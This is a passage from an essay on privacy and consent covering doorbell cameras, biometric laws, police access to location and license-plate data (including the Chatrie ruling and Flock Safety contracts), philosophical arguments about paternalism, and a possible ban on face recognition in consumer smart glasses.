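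The court ruled that a camera covering a public space falls outside the exemption for household activities, so data protection law applied to Ryneš. It added that the law can still take into account an owner's interest in protecting his family and property. This is sensible because people who walk past may both lose privacy and gain from a safer street. The ruling requires someone to weigh that loss against that gain, which the owner did not need to do when only his own interests counted.

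Recording audio can be harder to justify than recording video. In 2021 an English county court ruled against a man in Oxfordshire whose doorbell and other cameras had recorded a neighbor. The judge accepted that preventing crime was a legitimate aim, but found the audio recording excessive because it could pick up conversations well beyond his property. A doorbell company could address much of this objection by turning audio off by default. The owner would still be able to see who had taken a parcel.

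Police can ask for such footage too, but a neighbor may object to the camera even if the police never ask. She passes it every day, so it records when she leaves, when she returns and who visits her. If six houses on her street have cameras, persuading one owner to remove his gives her almost no privacy back. As with the sisters' data, each camera adds little to what the others already reveal, even though together they reveal a great deal.

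### What biometric laws add

Biometric laws cover measurements that identify a person, such as face geometry or a voiceprint. The strictest in the US, the Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008, requires companies to tell people in writing and get their written consent before collecting such data. People can sue for $1,000 if a violation is careless, or $5,000 if it is reckless or deliberate.

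This law has affected what companies sell. In December 2025, Amazon's Ring introduced Familiar Faces, which lets the owner of a doorbell camera label up to 50 faces so that the device can announce who is at the door. The feature is off by default, but once it is on, the camera has to check the face of everyone who approaches in order to recognize a friend, including couriers who have never heard of the feature. Ring did not offer it in Illinois, Texas or Portland, Oregon, which all have biometric rules. Owners there went without a convenience, but the feature could not scan their visitors' faces without consent.

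Illinois law protects people who are not a company's customers, at least in principle. Clayton Zellmer, who did not use Facebook, sued the company for analyzing his face in photographs that his friends uploaded. In 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that the law could apply to nonusers even if Facebook had no practical way to ask for their consent. But Zellmer lost because the court found that the numerical "face signatures" Facebook made from nonusers' photographs could not identify anyone.

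A Bee transcript is not biometric data, since it contains only words. If the software learns to recognize the sister's voice so that it can label her words with her name, it may need a voiceprint. The law could then apply, and it might protect the sound of her voice more than her diagnosis.

The Atlantic Council asks whether biometric laws apply at all if a faceprint never leaves the device, since most legislators had central databases in mind. In 2022, an Illinois appeals court ruled that Apple did not possess or collect the face and fingerprint data on users' iPhones, because the data stayed on the devices and under the users' control. If courts reason the same way about glasses that recognize faces without an internet connection, the manufacturer might escape liability. The Illinois law also applies to individuals, so a bystander could perhaps sue the wearer instead, but she would need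 to know that the glasses had recognized her and who the wearer was.

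## When government buys or demands the data

Governments write privacy laws, but they also use the data companies collect. A detective can ask a company where a phone has been, buy similar records from a data broker, or search photos of passing cars from cameras her city rents. Someone who gives data to a company in return for a useful service may therefore be giving it to the police as well. Even people who think government should not regulate such exchanges may want strict limits on what it can learn from them.

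### How police obtain data

A detective investigating a pharmacy burglary might want to know who was nearby that night. She has several ways to find out, and they differ mainly in whom she has to persuade.

| Route | Who has to agree | Usual condition |
|---|---|---|
| Warrant | A judge | Probable cause to expect evidence, and a specific description of what to search |
| Subpoena | A prosecutor, grand jury or agency | The records are relevant to an investigation |
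| Purchase | A data broker | The price, and any rules the agency has set for itself |
| Request for footage | The camera's owner | The owner is willing |
| Contract with a surveillance company | Whoever controls the budget | Local rules, if there are any |

Police usually send a warrant or subpoena for such records to the company, so its customers may not find out in time to object.

The records that brokers sell often come from advertising. Phones have an advertising ID, a number that lets advertisers recognize them. When an app has ad space to sell, it may send this ID and the phone's location to an automated auction. Bidders can keep this information even if they lose, and brokers combine it into databases that customers can search by place. If a phone spends every night at the same house, its owner is easy to identify, even though the ID is not a name.

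Owners of shop and doorbell cameras can give police their footage without a warrant, even though most of the people in it had no say. Some cities also connect private cameras to a police center, where officers can watch the footage live.

### The third-party doctrine

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches, so police usually need a warrant to search for evidence. But they need one only if what they do counts as a search. Since *Katz v. United States* (1967), this has generally depended on whether they invade an expectation of privacy that society accepts as reasonable.

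In *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), police had a telephone company record the numbers that a robbery suspect dialed from home. The Supreme Court ruled that this was not a search, because the suspect had voluntarily given the numbers to the company. It had ruled the same way on bank records three years earlier. Under this "third-party doctrine", people who share information with a company take the risk that the company will pass it to the government.

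The doctrine resembles the acceptance argument but goes further. The suspect chose to let the telephone company know whom he called, and the Court treated this as a choice to let the police know too. *Carpenter's Curiosities* (2018) points out that the rule was hard to reconcile even with *Katz*, in which the Court protected a phone call although Katz was sharing information with his bookie.

The Court limited the doctrine in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018). Police investigating a series of robberies had obtained records of the cell towers that Timothy Carpenter's phone had connected to. The Court ruled that obtaining seven days of such records is a search. It reasoned that the records reveal far more than a list of phone numbers does. It also reasoned that people do not really volunteer them, because phones create them automatically and modern life is difficult without a phone. The Court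 left open whether police could obtain records covering a shorter period without a warrant.

The Supreme Court answered that question in *Chatrie v. United States*, decided in June 2026. After a man robbed a Virginia credit union of $195,000 in 2019, police obtained a geofence warrant, which orders a company to identify phones that were in a particular area at a particular time. The data came from Location History, a Google feature that recorded a phone's position about every two minutes, to within about 20 meters. Google first gave police anonymous records for 19 users who had been within 150 meters of the credit union. Police picked nine of them, and Google supplied two hours of their movements, including outside the area. Police then asked for the names of three users, including Okello Chatrie.

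Six of the nine justices agreed that this was a search, although it covered only two hours. The government had argued that Chatrie chose to share his location, since users had to turn on Location History and only about a third of Google account holders had. If the government had won, police would not have needed a warrant to trace the past movements of anyone who had tapped a consent screen.

The Supreme Court majority rejected this argument partly because of how Google got users to opt in. Google asked repeatedly, and often warned that a device would not "work correctly" otherwise. It did not tell users how often it would record their location, or that it might give the records to the government. Critics of commercial consent screens make similar objections. The majority also thought the share of users who accept was a poor test. The government's lawyer had conceded that the case would be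 "much closer" if 80 percent had turned the feature on, so a person's constitutional rights could have depended on how many other people used it.

The dissenters had a point that users could refuse Location History. Phones worked without it, so it was much easier to avoid than the cell tower records in *Carpenter*. But a user who freely turns it on to remember which restaurant she liked has agreed only to let Google keep the record for her, not to let the police see it.

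Justice Samuel Alito asked in dissent why location records deserve more protection than bank records, which can reveal as much, and whether police would now need a warrant for someone's Amazon purchases. *Breaking Down the Implications of the Landmark Chatrie Ruling* (Laperruque and Ringrose, 2026) finds a two-part test in the decision. The two parts are whether the data are highly sensitive and whether the customer shared them because she wanted the company to see or use them. Under this test, police should need a warrant to get a Bee wearer's transcripts from the company, because she stores them there for her own use.

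Her sister is in a weaker position. Defendants generally cannot object to a search that violated only someone else's rights. If police illegally took a transcript from the wearer's account and found something incriminating about the sister, she might be unable to keep it out of court. If the wearer gave them the transcript, police would not need a warrant.

Experts disagree about how far the decision goes. In Stanford Law School's *Stanford’s Orin Kerr on Court’s Decision Requiring Warrant for Google Location Data*, Kerr, a Fourth Amendment specialist, calls it surprising and expansive, while Just Security's *Fencing with Fourth Amendment* describes it as mostly a modest extension of *Carpenter*. The justices left a lower court to decide whether the warrant in Chatrie's case was valid.

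By the time of the ruling, Google had already stopped most of these searches. It received 982 geofence warrants in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020. In 2023 it announced that it would store Location History on users' own devices, and it says it has been unable to answer such warrants since July 2025. Google thus protected its users before the Supreme Court did, though only after years of collecting the records and answering the warrants. Its early action supports the case for leaving privacy to the market, but Bloch-Wehba (2026) objects in *Who's Regulating Police Technology?* that companies make such decisions neither predictably nor democratically.

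### Buying what would otherwise need a warrant

The police in *Chatrie* demanded the data, and the Court did not say whether police need a warrant for data they buy. Federal agencies have bought location data without one. The Brennan Center (2026), a legal policy institute, lists the FBI, the Drug Enforcement Administration, the Department of Defense and the tax authority among the reported buyers. In March 2026 the FBI told the Senate that it was still buying location data, according to Techdirt's *FBI Tells Senate It’s Still Bypassing 4th Amendment By Purchasing Location Data* (2026). Police can also buy telephone records and medical and insurance claims, according to the Cato Institute's *ICE Buys Its Way Around Fourth Amendment*.

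According to Resch's *Surveillance for Sale*, Laperruque compares this to police paying a landlord for a spare key instead of getting a warrant to search a tenant's home. The comparison is inexact because a landlord generally has no right to let the police in, whereas a broker may be legally entitled to sell its records to anyone. An agency can reasonably ask why it should be the only customer that needs a warrant. The best answer is that other customers cannot arrest people. An advertiser that draws the wrong conclusion from a phone's movements wastes an advertisement, but a detective who makes the same mistake may search the wrong house.

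These purchases also put the data to uses far beyond what people originally agreed to. Someone who lets a weather app use her location wants a local forecast. She probably does not know that the app sends her location to an auction, where a broker with government customers may collect it.

In 2024 the House of Representatives passed the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which would have required a warrant for such purchases, but it did not become law. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that usually opposes regulating business, regrets this in *The Federal Government Has a New Plan to Access Your Private Data*. Its position shows that someone can favor free markets in data and still want to keep the government from buying it.

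The *Government Surveillance Reform Act of 2026* (2026), a U.S. Senate bill, would ban federal law enforcement from buying personal data from brokers and extend Section 702, a foreign surveillance power, for four years. In June 2026 the House failed to pass even a short-term extension of Section 702, according to Roll Call's *House vote puts surveillance authority on path to lapse* (2026).

People can hardly challenge government data purchases they don't know about. In September 2026 the intelligence agencies published their first report on the commercial data they buy. *Where Is Federal Law Enforcement's Data-Buying Transparency?* (Sherman, 2026) argues that federal law enforcement should have to disclose its purchases too.

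### Flock Safety's license plate readers

Local governments also pay companies to collect data for them. Flock Safety, an Atlanta company, rents out automatic license plate readers, cameras that photograph passing cars. Its software reads each plate, notes features such as the car's color or roof rack, and alerts officers if the plate matches one on a list of stolen cars or wanted people. Flock normally keeps records for 30 days whether or not they match, so the detective investigating the burglary could look for every white pickup truck that passed the pharmacy that night.

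Police departments can let other departments search their Flock cameras, and Flock's national search has generally been open only to departments that share theirs. Homeowners' associations and shops also rent Flock cameras and can give police access. The network therefore becomes more useful to each department as others join.

Carrollton, Texas, has 82 Flock cameras, according to *'It's the best tool we have.' Carrollton renews Flock camera contract* (Rivas Valenzuela, 2026). If each photographed 5,000 cars a day, the city would have more than 12 million records at any time. Very few would concern a crime. The EFF and MuckRock, a public records group, found that 99.5 percent of the plates that 173 agencies scanned in 2016 and 2017 were not on any police list.

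Supporters say the readers help solve serious crimes. Mayor Jared Kraham of Binghamton, New York, credits them with helping in hundreds of investigations, including homicides, according to Pipe Dream's *Binghamton City Council urges Kraham to terminate Flock Safety contract* (2026). Flock has said its technology helps police solve about 10 percent of reported crimes in the United States, a figure from a 2024 study by its own employees. One of the academics who oversaw the study later told the news site 404 Media that police records were too varied and incomplete for a meaningful analysis.

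Even an accurate count of such cases would not show how many crimes police solved because of plate readers. If detectives used the readers in 100 cases that ended in an arrest, but would have solved 85 of them anyway, the readers made the difference in 15. Measuring that difference requires comparing places that have readers with similar places that don't. In a randomized experiment in Virginia, published in 2011, Cynthia Lum and colleagues found that patrols with plate readers did not reduce crime in high-crime areas. But the experiment tested whether a few readers on patrol cars deterred crime, not whether a large fixed network helped detectives. Such networks probably help find stolen cars and getaway vehicles, but the available figures do not show how often.

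Mistakes can harm innocent people. In 2020, police in Aurora, Colorado, ordered a woman and four girls to lie on the ground after a plate reader flagged her car as stolen. The stolen vehicle was actually a motorcycle from another state with the same plate number.

Officers have also misused the network. A police chief in Sedgwick, Kansas, used Flock more than 200 times to track his former girlfriend and her new partner. In May 2025 a Texas sheriff's office searched more than 83,000 cameras nationwide for a woman who had had an abortion. The sheriff said her family feared for her safety, but records later showed that his deputies had opened an investigation into the death of the fetus. That August, Illinois officials said Flock had let US Customs and Border Protection search Illinois cameras in violation of state law, and Flock paused its trial programs with federal agencies.

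Some of these cases came to light because Flock logs each search and the reason the officer gives. The log is a useful safeguard, but it works poorly against an officer who just types "investigation".

Drivers may never learn that police tracked them unless they face charges, according to *Visible Policing*. As of 2021, courts had consistently ruled that reading plates is not a search. *Chatrie* might lead courts to rule differently, because a month of records from hundreds of cameras can reveal a great deal about a person. But the majority distinguished an older car-tracking case partly because police in that case had followed the car only on public roads, where plate readers also work.

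### City councils vote

Courts have allowed license plate readers and Congress has passed no law about them, so cities have had to decide whether to use them. Austin, Texas, let its program lapse in June 2025, and Evanston, Illinois, moved to end its contract that August. A Binghamton councilor said a year later that more than 80 municipalities in 28 states had ended Flock contracts in the previous five years. Flock says more than 5,000 police agencies use its products, so most of its customers have stayed.

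Two Missouri cities about 30 miles apart reached opposite decisions in 2026 on whether to renew their contracts with Flock Safety. Jefferson City renewed its agreement in August with one dissenting vote (Kaminski, 2026, *Jefferson City Council renews Flock agreement amid nationwide debate over its use*). Columbia's council voted 5–2 against renewal in November, after dozens of residents urged it to leave Flock (Matos, 2026, *Columbia City Council votes not to renew contract with Flock Safety*).

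Carrollton renewed its Flock contract in September despite residents' concerns about surveillance and cost. Oklahoma City renewed its own in August by a vote of 5–3, after police disclosed two cases of misuse by officers (Frank, 2026, *Oklahoma City renews Flock surveillance camera contract despite privacy concerns*). The council also imposed oversight on the company for the first time (Smothers, 2026, *City Council votes to renew contract for controversial Flock cameras*). Albany, California, let its Flock contract expire and rejected a smaller replacement from Motorola, mainly over worries about privacy and immigration enforcement (Aleksey, 2026, *Flock is out*).

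A local vote can address cameras on public roads, which drivers cannot opt out of through their choices as consumers. A city council can decide for all residents, and those who dislike the result know whom to vote against. Residents who want more cameras, perhaps because someone stole their car, can take part too. Cities can also choose differently, which suits people's varied preferences better than a single national rule would.

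But a resident whose city cancels its camera contract still drives past the cameras in the next town, where she has no vote. Her city also loses easy access to its neighbors' records. A council might therefore keep its cameras even if it would prefer that no city had them, just as students stayed on TikTok while wishing that everyone would leave.

A council may also vote on a narrower question than the one residents care about. In October 2026 Reno, Nevada, dropped Flock but approved an eight-year, $21.8 million agreement with another police supplier, Axon, by a vote of 5–2. Heath (2026) reports in *Flock is out in Reno* that the agreement includes replacement plate readers. The change satisfied residents who objected to Flock in particular, but left the city with a long contract for the plate readers that others opposed.

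Some councils don't get to decide, as in Binghamton, where the council could only urge the mayor to end the contract because he alone had the authority. Elsewhere, a police department may be able to buy a few cameras without a vote if the contract is small enough. Laws in Oakland and Seattle require council approval before police acquire surveillance technology. Even when a council does vote, its members get much of their information from the police and the company, and the people who attend a hearing may not be typical of the city's residents.

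Local votes therefore work best on matters a city controls, such as whether to rent cameras and how long to keep the records. They work less well once other agencies can search the data. A council can forbid sharing, but it depends on the company to enforce the ban, and the Illinois case suggests that even a state law may not prevent sharing.

### Whether the state can restrain itself

A skeptic of regulation can argue that government is a poor guardian of privacy, because an agency that buys location data benefits when companies collect more of it. In 2024 the FTC reached a settlement with the broker Gravy Analytics and its subsidiary Venntel, which had sold location data to federal agencies. The settlement barred them from selling sensitive location data, except for some national security and law enforcement purposes.

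Friedman and Ponomarenko argue in *Democratic Policing* (2015) that the police threaten Americans' liberties more than any other agency, yet are the least regulated. In *Surveillance and the Tyrant Test* (2022), Ferguson proposes judging police technology on the assumption that those in power will abuse it.

This is a strong reason to limit what government can obtain, but it does little to justify letting companies collect whatever they like, because police cannot buy or demand records that do not exist. A person who distrusts the state but defends unlimited commercial collection has to rely on the state to restrain itself from obtaining what companies collect.

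Government also doesn't have the single interest that the skeptic assumes. The FTC restricted a company that supplied other federal agencies, and the Supreme Court ruled against the Justice Department in *Chatrie*. According to Techdirt's *3rd party doctrine*, federal judges in Mississippi have rejected warrants for "tower dumps", which seek data on every phone that connected to a cell tower. But these checks can be slow. The Supreme Court ruled seven years after the police searched Google's records, and by then Google had changed its system. Friedman and Ponomarenko therefore want the public to have a say in police methods before officers use them, instead of leaving judges to review the results.

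Germany's Constitutional Court set a much stricter national limit in 2018, when it ruled on a Bavarian law that let police check license plates against lists of wanted vehicles. The court held that each check interferes with the driver's right to control information about herself, even if there is no match and the police delete the record at once. Police therefore need a sufficiently serious reason to check plates. A 2021 federal law allows them to use plate readers for a limited time to search for vehicles in serious criminal cases, but requires immediate deletion when a plate does not match. Detectives can look for a car they already suspect, but they cannot search through a month of other people's past journeys to find one, so some crimes will probably go unsolved.

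## Whether government may overrule a choice people make

Premise 5 of the acceptance argument is that the state should not overrule a person's choice about her own affairs. Whether a privacy law overrules such a choice depends on the law's purpose. Some laws correct a market failure, so that people get what they would choose under better conditions. Others override a choice that is already informed and free.

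### Repairing a choice and overriding one

A law that requires cookie banners to show a "reject" button fixes how the choice is offered. It helps people who want to refuse, and everyone else can still accept. Banning tracking cookies would instead override the choice of people who like relevant advertising and know what they give up for it.

The philosopher John Stuart Mill drew a similar line in *On Liberty* (1859). If a man is about to step onto an unsafe bridge and there is no time to warn him, Mill thought an official could seize him without really infringing his liberty, because the man does not want to fall into the river. But if the bridge is merely risky, Mill thought the official should warn him and let him decide.

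Cofone (2023) argues in *The Traditionalist Approach to Privacy* that people have no actual choices about their data beyond mechanically agreeing to privacy policies, because they lack alternatives and don't know the risks they are taking. If he is right, many privacy laws don't overrule people's choices, because people had no real choice to begin with.

A compulsory rule can repair some people's choices while overriding those of others. Most TikTok users in the campus experiment put a negative value on the app's presence, so a rule that made everyone leave would have given them an outcome they wanted but could not achieve alone. It would also have overridden the minority who were glad to have TikTok.

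Regulators can also misuse the idea of repair by claiming that nobody who understood a choice they dislike would make it. Before saying so, they should have evidence of what people choose when conditions improve. In the survey by Turow and colleagues, acceptance of supermarket tracking fell by about half when interviewers mentioned that the store might infer people's income, so better information might change many such choices. A government that wants to stop the choices people still make when better informed needs a different argument.

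### Mill and the sale of freedom

Mill held that society may use force against a competent adult only to prevent harm to others, not for the adult's own good. He thought each person knows her own circumstances better than anyone else and cares more about how her life goes. He also argued that when the public interferes in purely personal conduct, it will probably do so wrongly. By this principle, the woman with the Bee may record every word she says to herself, even if that is unwise, but the principle might not protect her recording of her sister, who could be harmed by it.

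Mill made one exception that defenders of privacy law often borrow. He thought the law should not enforce a contract in which a person sells herself into slavery. We respect her choices for the sake of her freedom, and this choice would end it, so he held that freedom does not include being "free not to be free".

Someone who sells a year of transcripts can still do almost everything she could do before, so the comparison with slavery is weak. But Mill thought his reasoning applied more widely, and he was wary of commitments that people can never get out of. A permanent license to use everything a person says, including for purposes nobody has invented yet, resembles such a commitment. The argument supports giving her a right to withdraw or making the license expire, but not stopping her from granting one.

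### Allen's case for unpopular privacy

Anita Allen, a philosopher and law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, would go further than Mill. In *Coercing Privacy* (Allen 1999), she worried that people were losing their taste for privacy. In *Reflections on coercing privacy*, Devins describes the threat she saw as an attack from within, by people who are free to lead private lives but don't value privacy. She thought it would be too difficult to change their minds by "preaching and teaching".

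Her later book, *Unpopular Privacy* (Allen 2011), defends a "modest paternalism". Allen argues that privacy protects dignity, trust and reputation, which keep a person's social, economic and political options open throughout her life. Since people need these things to live as free citizens, whatever else they want, she concludes that a liberal government may sometimes make them keep privacy they would rather give up. She sees "a place for nudging and coercing privacy" even when people resent it.

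Allen points out that the law already imposes a good deal of privacy. Doctors and lawyers have to keep secrets they could sell, insider trading laws require silence about valuable information, and some places require strippers to wear thongs. But these laws mostly do not protect people from themselves. Medical confidentiality protects the patient, who can usually waive it, and insider trading laws protect other investors. The rule for strippers seems to rest on a view of public decency that many liberals reject.

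A closer example is the US law that requires websites to get a parent's permission before collecting data from children under 13. In *Liberalism and Concealment*, a review of Allen's book, the law professor Eric Posner observes that such laws do not cover adults, although "adults blunder, too". Mill treated children and adults differently because he applied his principle only to people with mature faculties.

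Allen's argument is most persuasive when a disclosure is permanent. A 19-year-old who publishes her psychiatric records may find at 35 that they have kept her from getting jobs she hadn't considered at 19. But secrecy can limit people's options too. Gay people who came out made it easier for others to do so, and a government that had prevented them from coming out, to protect them from the consequences, would not have helped them. A regulator cannot easily tell in advance which disclosures people will regret.

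*An Ethical Duty to Protect One's Own Information Privacy* (Allen 2013) argues that people have a moral duty to protect their own privacy. Allen's short essay *Hiding Our Unpopular Privacy* quotes a 1770 diary entry in which John Adams called discretion "a duty and a virtue". This is good advice for someone tempted to tell an AI assistant everything, but it does not show that government should enforce the duty, just as a duty to develop one's talents would not justify compulsory music lessons.

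### Privacy that people share

Other writers defend limits on choice to protect other people. Priscilla Regan, a political scientist, argued in *Legislating Privacy* (1995) that democracy depends on privacy, and that modern technology makes it hard for anyone to have much privacy unless everyone has a similar minimum. Cohen (2013), a law professor at Georgetown, adds that privacy protects the play and experimentation that produce new ideas, so losing it harms a society's intellectual and political culture as well as individuals.

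*Privacy as a Public Good* (Fairfield and Engel, 2015) connects this idea to economics. A public good, such as clean air, is not used up when people enjoy it and is hard to keep from those who did not pay for it. Economists study such goods with a game. In one version, four people each have $10 and can put any amount of it into a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot by 1.6 and divides it equally among them, so each dollar a player contributes returns only 40 cents to her. Each player ends up with $16 if everyone contributes everything, compared with $10 if nobody contributes.

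Real people contribute something where a selfish player would contribute nothing, and they contribute more if they can talk to each other or punish those who hold back. Fairfield and Engel conclude that communities can sometimes protect privacy without heavy-handed government. Friends can agree not to record dinner, for example, but strangers in a city have no chance to make such an agreement. Regan (2016), in *Response to Privacy as a Public Good*, asks what kind of government intervention might be necessary.

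The secret ballot shows why a group might want privacy that no member can waive. A voter may tell anyone how she voted, but she marks her ballot alone, so nobody can check. If she could prove her vote, an employer could demand the proof, and colleagues who refused to supply it would look disloyal. Mandatory secrecy overrides the informed choice of a voter who wants to sell her vote, but someone who rejects all paternalism can still support it because it protects other voters.

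Campaigners sometimes use the term "public good" more loosely than economists do. Consumers International's *Reimagining Privacy in the AI Era*, a campaign launched in September 2026, calls personal data privacy a public good, meaning a "shared societal interest". The confidentiality of a file is not a public good in the economists' sense, because a hospital can keep one patient's file confidential and leak another's, though anonymity on a busy street comes much closer.

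### Data as a relation between people

Salomé Viljoen, a law professor at the University of Michigan, thinks most reform proposals misunderstand what data are for. Some would give people more control over their data, and others would pay them for it. In *A Relational Theory of Data Governance* (2021), Viljoen argues that both approaches treat data as an individual matter. In *A theoretical provocation to consider data governance* (2021), she writes that the point of producing data is to put people into "population-based relations with one another".

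Suppose a lender learns from thousands of transcripts that people who often mention their landlord tend to miss payments. It then refuses a loan to a man who has never owned a recorder but has complained about his landlord online. The people who supplied the transcripts may have agreed and been paid fairly, but that does not help him. Externality models in the economic literature treat a similar effect as a cost. Viljoen also asks whether the relation between the lender and the people it sorts is just, which a payment would not settle.

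She wants democratic institutions to decide which data relations are acceptable. This could lead to more data collection as well as less. A public water agency might have good reason to record each household's water use during a drought, even if some households object. A company collecting the same readings for profit might not have a good enough reason. On this view, a person's consent is not enough to justify collection, and it is not always necessary.

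That seriously limits individual choice, and a majority could use it to approve surveillance that falls mainly on a minority. Viljoen's standard of equality would count against such a decision, but people disagree about what equality requires, and those who lose the vote may reasonably want a right to refuse.

### The norms of a setting

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity also gives consent a smaller role. In *Privacy in Context* (2010), she argues that each social setting has norms about who may share what information about whom, with whom and on what terms. If a patient tells her doctor about a lump, the doctor may tell a specialist but not the patient's boss. Consent is only one of the possible terms, which also include confidentiality, need and legal duty.

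The theory explains what seems wrong when a shop learns what the woman and her sister discussed at lunch. The sister told a relative in confidence, and now the shop has the information for a different purpose. Even if the sister had agreed on a consent screen, Nissenbaum could ask whether sharing the information with the shop serves the purposes of family life. Similarly, if a doctor asked patients to sign forms releasing their records to employers, and sick people stayed away as a result, the practice would damage medicine even though the patients who signed had consented.

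Norms can be bad, though, and there may be none yet for a new device. Nissenbaum treats a departure from existing norms as suspect, but thinks a better result can justify it. This lets customs change, but someone has to judge whether the result is better, and people who disagree about smart glasses on a train will probably also disagree about what a train carriage is for.

In *How to Get the Property Out of Privacy Law*, Bambauer (2024) reaches a partly similar position for more practical reasons. She thinks requiring consent for each use of data is unprincipled and, in the age of AI, unworkable. She wants lawmakers to define zones of privacy and safe harbors for permitted uses, whatever the person has agreed to. Companies would know what they may do, but a person could not give up a zone's protection for money or refuse a permitted use.

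### What overriding people costs

The most familiar objection to paternalism is that it treats adults as incompetent. This objection applies to Allen's proposals, but much less to the secret ballot, since a competent voter can still harm others by proving her vote. People also accept some paternalism when the burden is small, and few drivers feel insulted by seat belt laws. A ban on keeping a searchable record of one's own life would be a larger intrusion, particularly for someone with a failing memory.

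Rules can also reflect the tastes of the people who write them. Richer and more educated people tend to put a higher price on privacy. Suppose a ban on tracking makes a free app charge $5 a month. A legislator who would pay $8 to avoid tracking gains $3, while a user who would pay only $2 either loses $3 or, if she can't afford the fee, loses the app. It's uncertain whether companies would start charging, and very few apps did after Apple introduced its tracking prompt. But the government should at least find out what poor people stand to lose before it overrides their choices.

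Regulators also have their own interests. An agency may want a larger budget or to avoid controversy, and a large company may welcome rules that its smaller rivals can't afford to follow. Public trust in the regulator also depends on who is in power. Between 2024 and 2026, the presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican. Over the same period, according to Pew Research Center (2026), the share of Democrats with little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively rose from 54 to 74 percent, while the share among Republicans fell from 70 to 61 percent.

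This is a reason to prefer rules that require little judgment. An inspector can check whether a recording light works without an opinion on how people should live, but an official who decides which truths a person should not reveal about herself needs much more of the public's trust.

### Consumers and citizens

The philosopher Mark Sagoff offers another reason to doubt that government should decide what to do by looking at what people buy. In *The Economy of the Earth* (1988), he described asking his students about Disney's plan to build a ski resort in a wild California valley. Many said they would visit the resort and few said they would visit the wilderness, yet they overwhelmingly opposed the plan. Sagoff concluded that people have preferences as consumers, about what they want for themselves, and judgments as citizens, about what their society should do. For example, someone who drives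 too fast can sincerely want the police to enforce the speed limit.

A woman who uses an AI assistant and votes to regulate it may therefore be consistent. An economist could explain some of these cases without assuming two sets of preferences. The students who used TikTok but wanted everyone to leave had a single preference, which they had no way to express in the market. Sagoff's account is more useful when someone supports a rule because she thinks it is right, even though it would leave her worse off.

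The recent polls in the table roughly test what people want as citizens. *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* (Vigers and Lall) reports a 2025 Gallup survey. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) separated its answers by how much people used AI. The other two polls come from Navigator Research's *Views of AI and Data Centers* and Security.org's *2026 Smart Glasses Market Report and Adoption Statistics*.

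| Poll | What it asked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Vigers and Lall | Should government keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly, or put speed first even if that means fewer rules? | 80% keep rules, 9% speed |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | Has government done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI? | 68% too little, 8% too much |
| Navigator Research | Should there be more regulation to limit AI's potential negative impact on society? | 60% more |
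| Security.org | Would you favor a law that makes smart glasses show a visible signal while they record? | 85% in favor, 4% against |

The Annenberg results bear most directly on the acceptance argument. Sixty-three percent of heavy AI users answered "too little", compared with 70 percent of light users and 71 percent of non-users. People who use AI a lot are therefore not necessarily satisfied with how government regulates it. But the question was about AI in general, so some of them may have been thinking about jobs or schools instead of their data.

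In a survey of 103 smart glasses owners by Security.org, a commercial review site, only 4 percent said they always told people nearby when they recorded in public, and 23 percent said they never did. The sample is small and does not represent all owners, but it suggests that a light would often be the only warning a stranger got. Security.org did not report separately what owners thought of the proposed law.

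Wording matters a great deal in such polls. It is hard to oppose limiting a "negative impact", as in Navigator's question. Gallup's question mentions a drawback, slower development of AI, but it is a remote one for most people. Respondents might answer differently if the rule would take away a feature they use. In a 2019 poll reported by SDM, a security industry magazine, support for limits on surveillance cameras fell from 36 to 18 percent when the question added that stores could then not use them against shoplifting. Support for limits on face recognition fell only from 26 to 24 percent.

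People don't favor every restriction, either. American voters' support for face recognition software rose from 42 percent in 2019 to 48 percent in August 2025 (Morning Consult, 2025). In Britain, 49 percent supported a ban on smart glasses in public spaces in March 2026, according to a YouGov figure quoted in *Smart glasses are destroying your right to privacy* (2026) by Stop Smart Glasses, which campaigns for such a ban. A December YouGov question, *Would you support or oppose a ban on smart glasses* (2026), describes the glasses by their cameras and internet connection and does not mention blind people who use them.

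Neither purchases nor polls should automatically count for more. A purchase costs the buyer money, but it reveals only what she wants given the products on sale and what everyone else is doing. A vote can change those conditions, but it costs the voter almost nothing. If a ban would cost her $100 a year and her vote has a one in ten million chance of deciding the matter, the expected cost of voting for it is a thousandth of a cent, so she can easily support a principle that she would not pay for.

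Which evidence is better depends on the decision. For a rule about shared conditions, such as cameras on the street, people's views as citizens deserve more weight, especially if the pollster has told them the rule's drawbacks. For a choice that affects only the woman, her own decision should usually prevail. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin warned against counting people's preferences about how others should live, since a majority could then vote away anybody's freedom. Support from users is more persuasive here than support from others, because users would give something up themselves, but the 63 percent of heavy users in support cannot consent for the other 37 percent.

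### A ban on face recognition in consumer glasses

Meta removed face recognition code from its glasses app in June 2026, days after *Wired* reported that the code was on millions of phones (Quintin and Alajaji, 2026, *Meta Strips Facial Recognition Code From Smart Glasses App After Public Outcry*). Public pressure worked in this case, but the decision doesn't prevent Meta or a rival from adding the feature later. That September, Norway was considering restrictions on face recognition in Meta's glasses (Hawkins, 2026, *Norway Considers Ban On Meta Glasses' New Facial Recognition Features*).

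Belgium, France, Germany, the Netherlands and Spain have since called for a common EU position on smart glasses, citing face recognition among the risks. Henna Virkkunen, an executive vice-president of the European Commission, agreed that safeguards were necessary but said she was confident in existing EU rules (Soares, 2026, *EU Privacy Overhaul Could Let Meta Use Smart Glasses Footage*).

A ban on face recognition in the glasses would not be paternalistic, because the wearer chooses the feature but strangers lose their anonymity. Mill's principle therefore allows government to consider one. Consent cannot solve the problem, because the glasses, like Ring's doorbell cameras, have to check a stranger's face before they can tell whether she has agreed. Nissenbaum's account also supports considering a ban, because people on a street can see each other's faces but do not usually learn each other's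 names and addresses.

The benefits also matter. The G7 DPAs' *Compendium of approaches on smart glasses* (2026), by the privacy regulators of seven large democracies, notes that smart glasses can help people with peripheral vision loss by warning them of hazards. The glasses can do this without identifying anyone. But a blind man might want them to tell him that his friend has come into the room, and someone who cannot recognize faces might want them to identify colleagues.

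A narrower rule could let glasses recognize people who have agreed to it, if the device checks faces without sending them anywhere and immediately deletes those it does not recognize. The glasses would still briefly scan strangers, but nobody would learn who they were. The case for banning the identification of strangers is strong, but the argument for extending the ban to people who consent depends on whether manufacturers can keep that exception from expanding.

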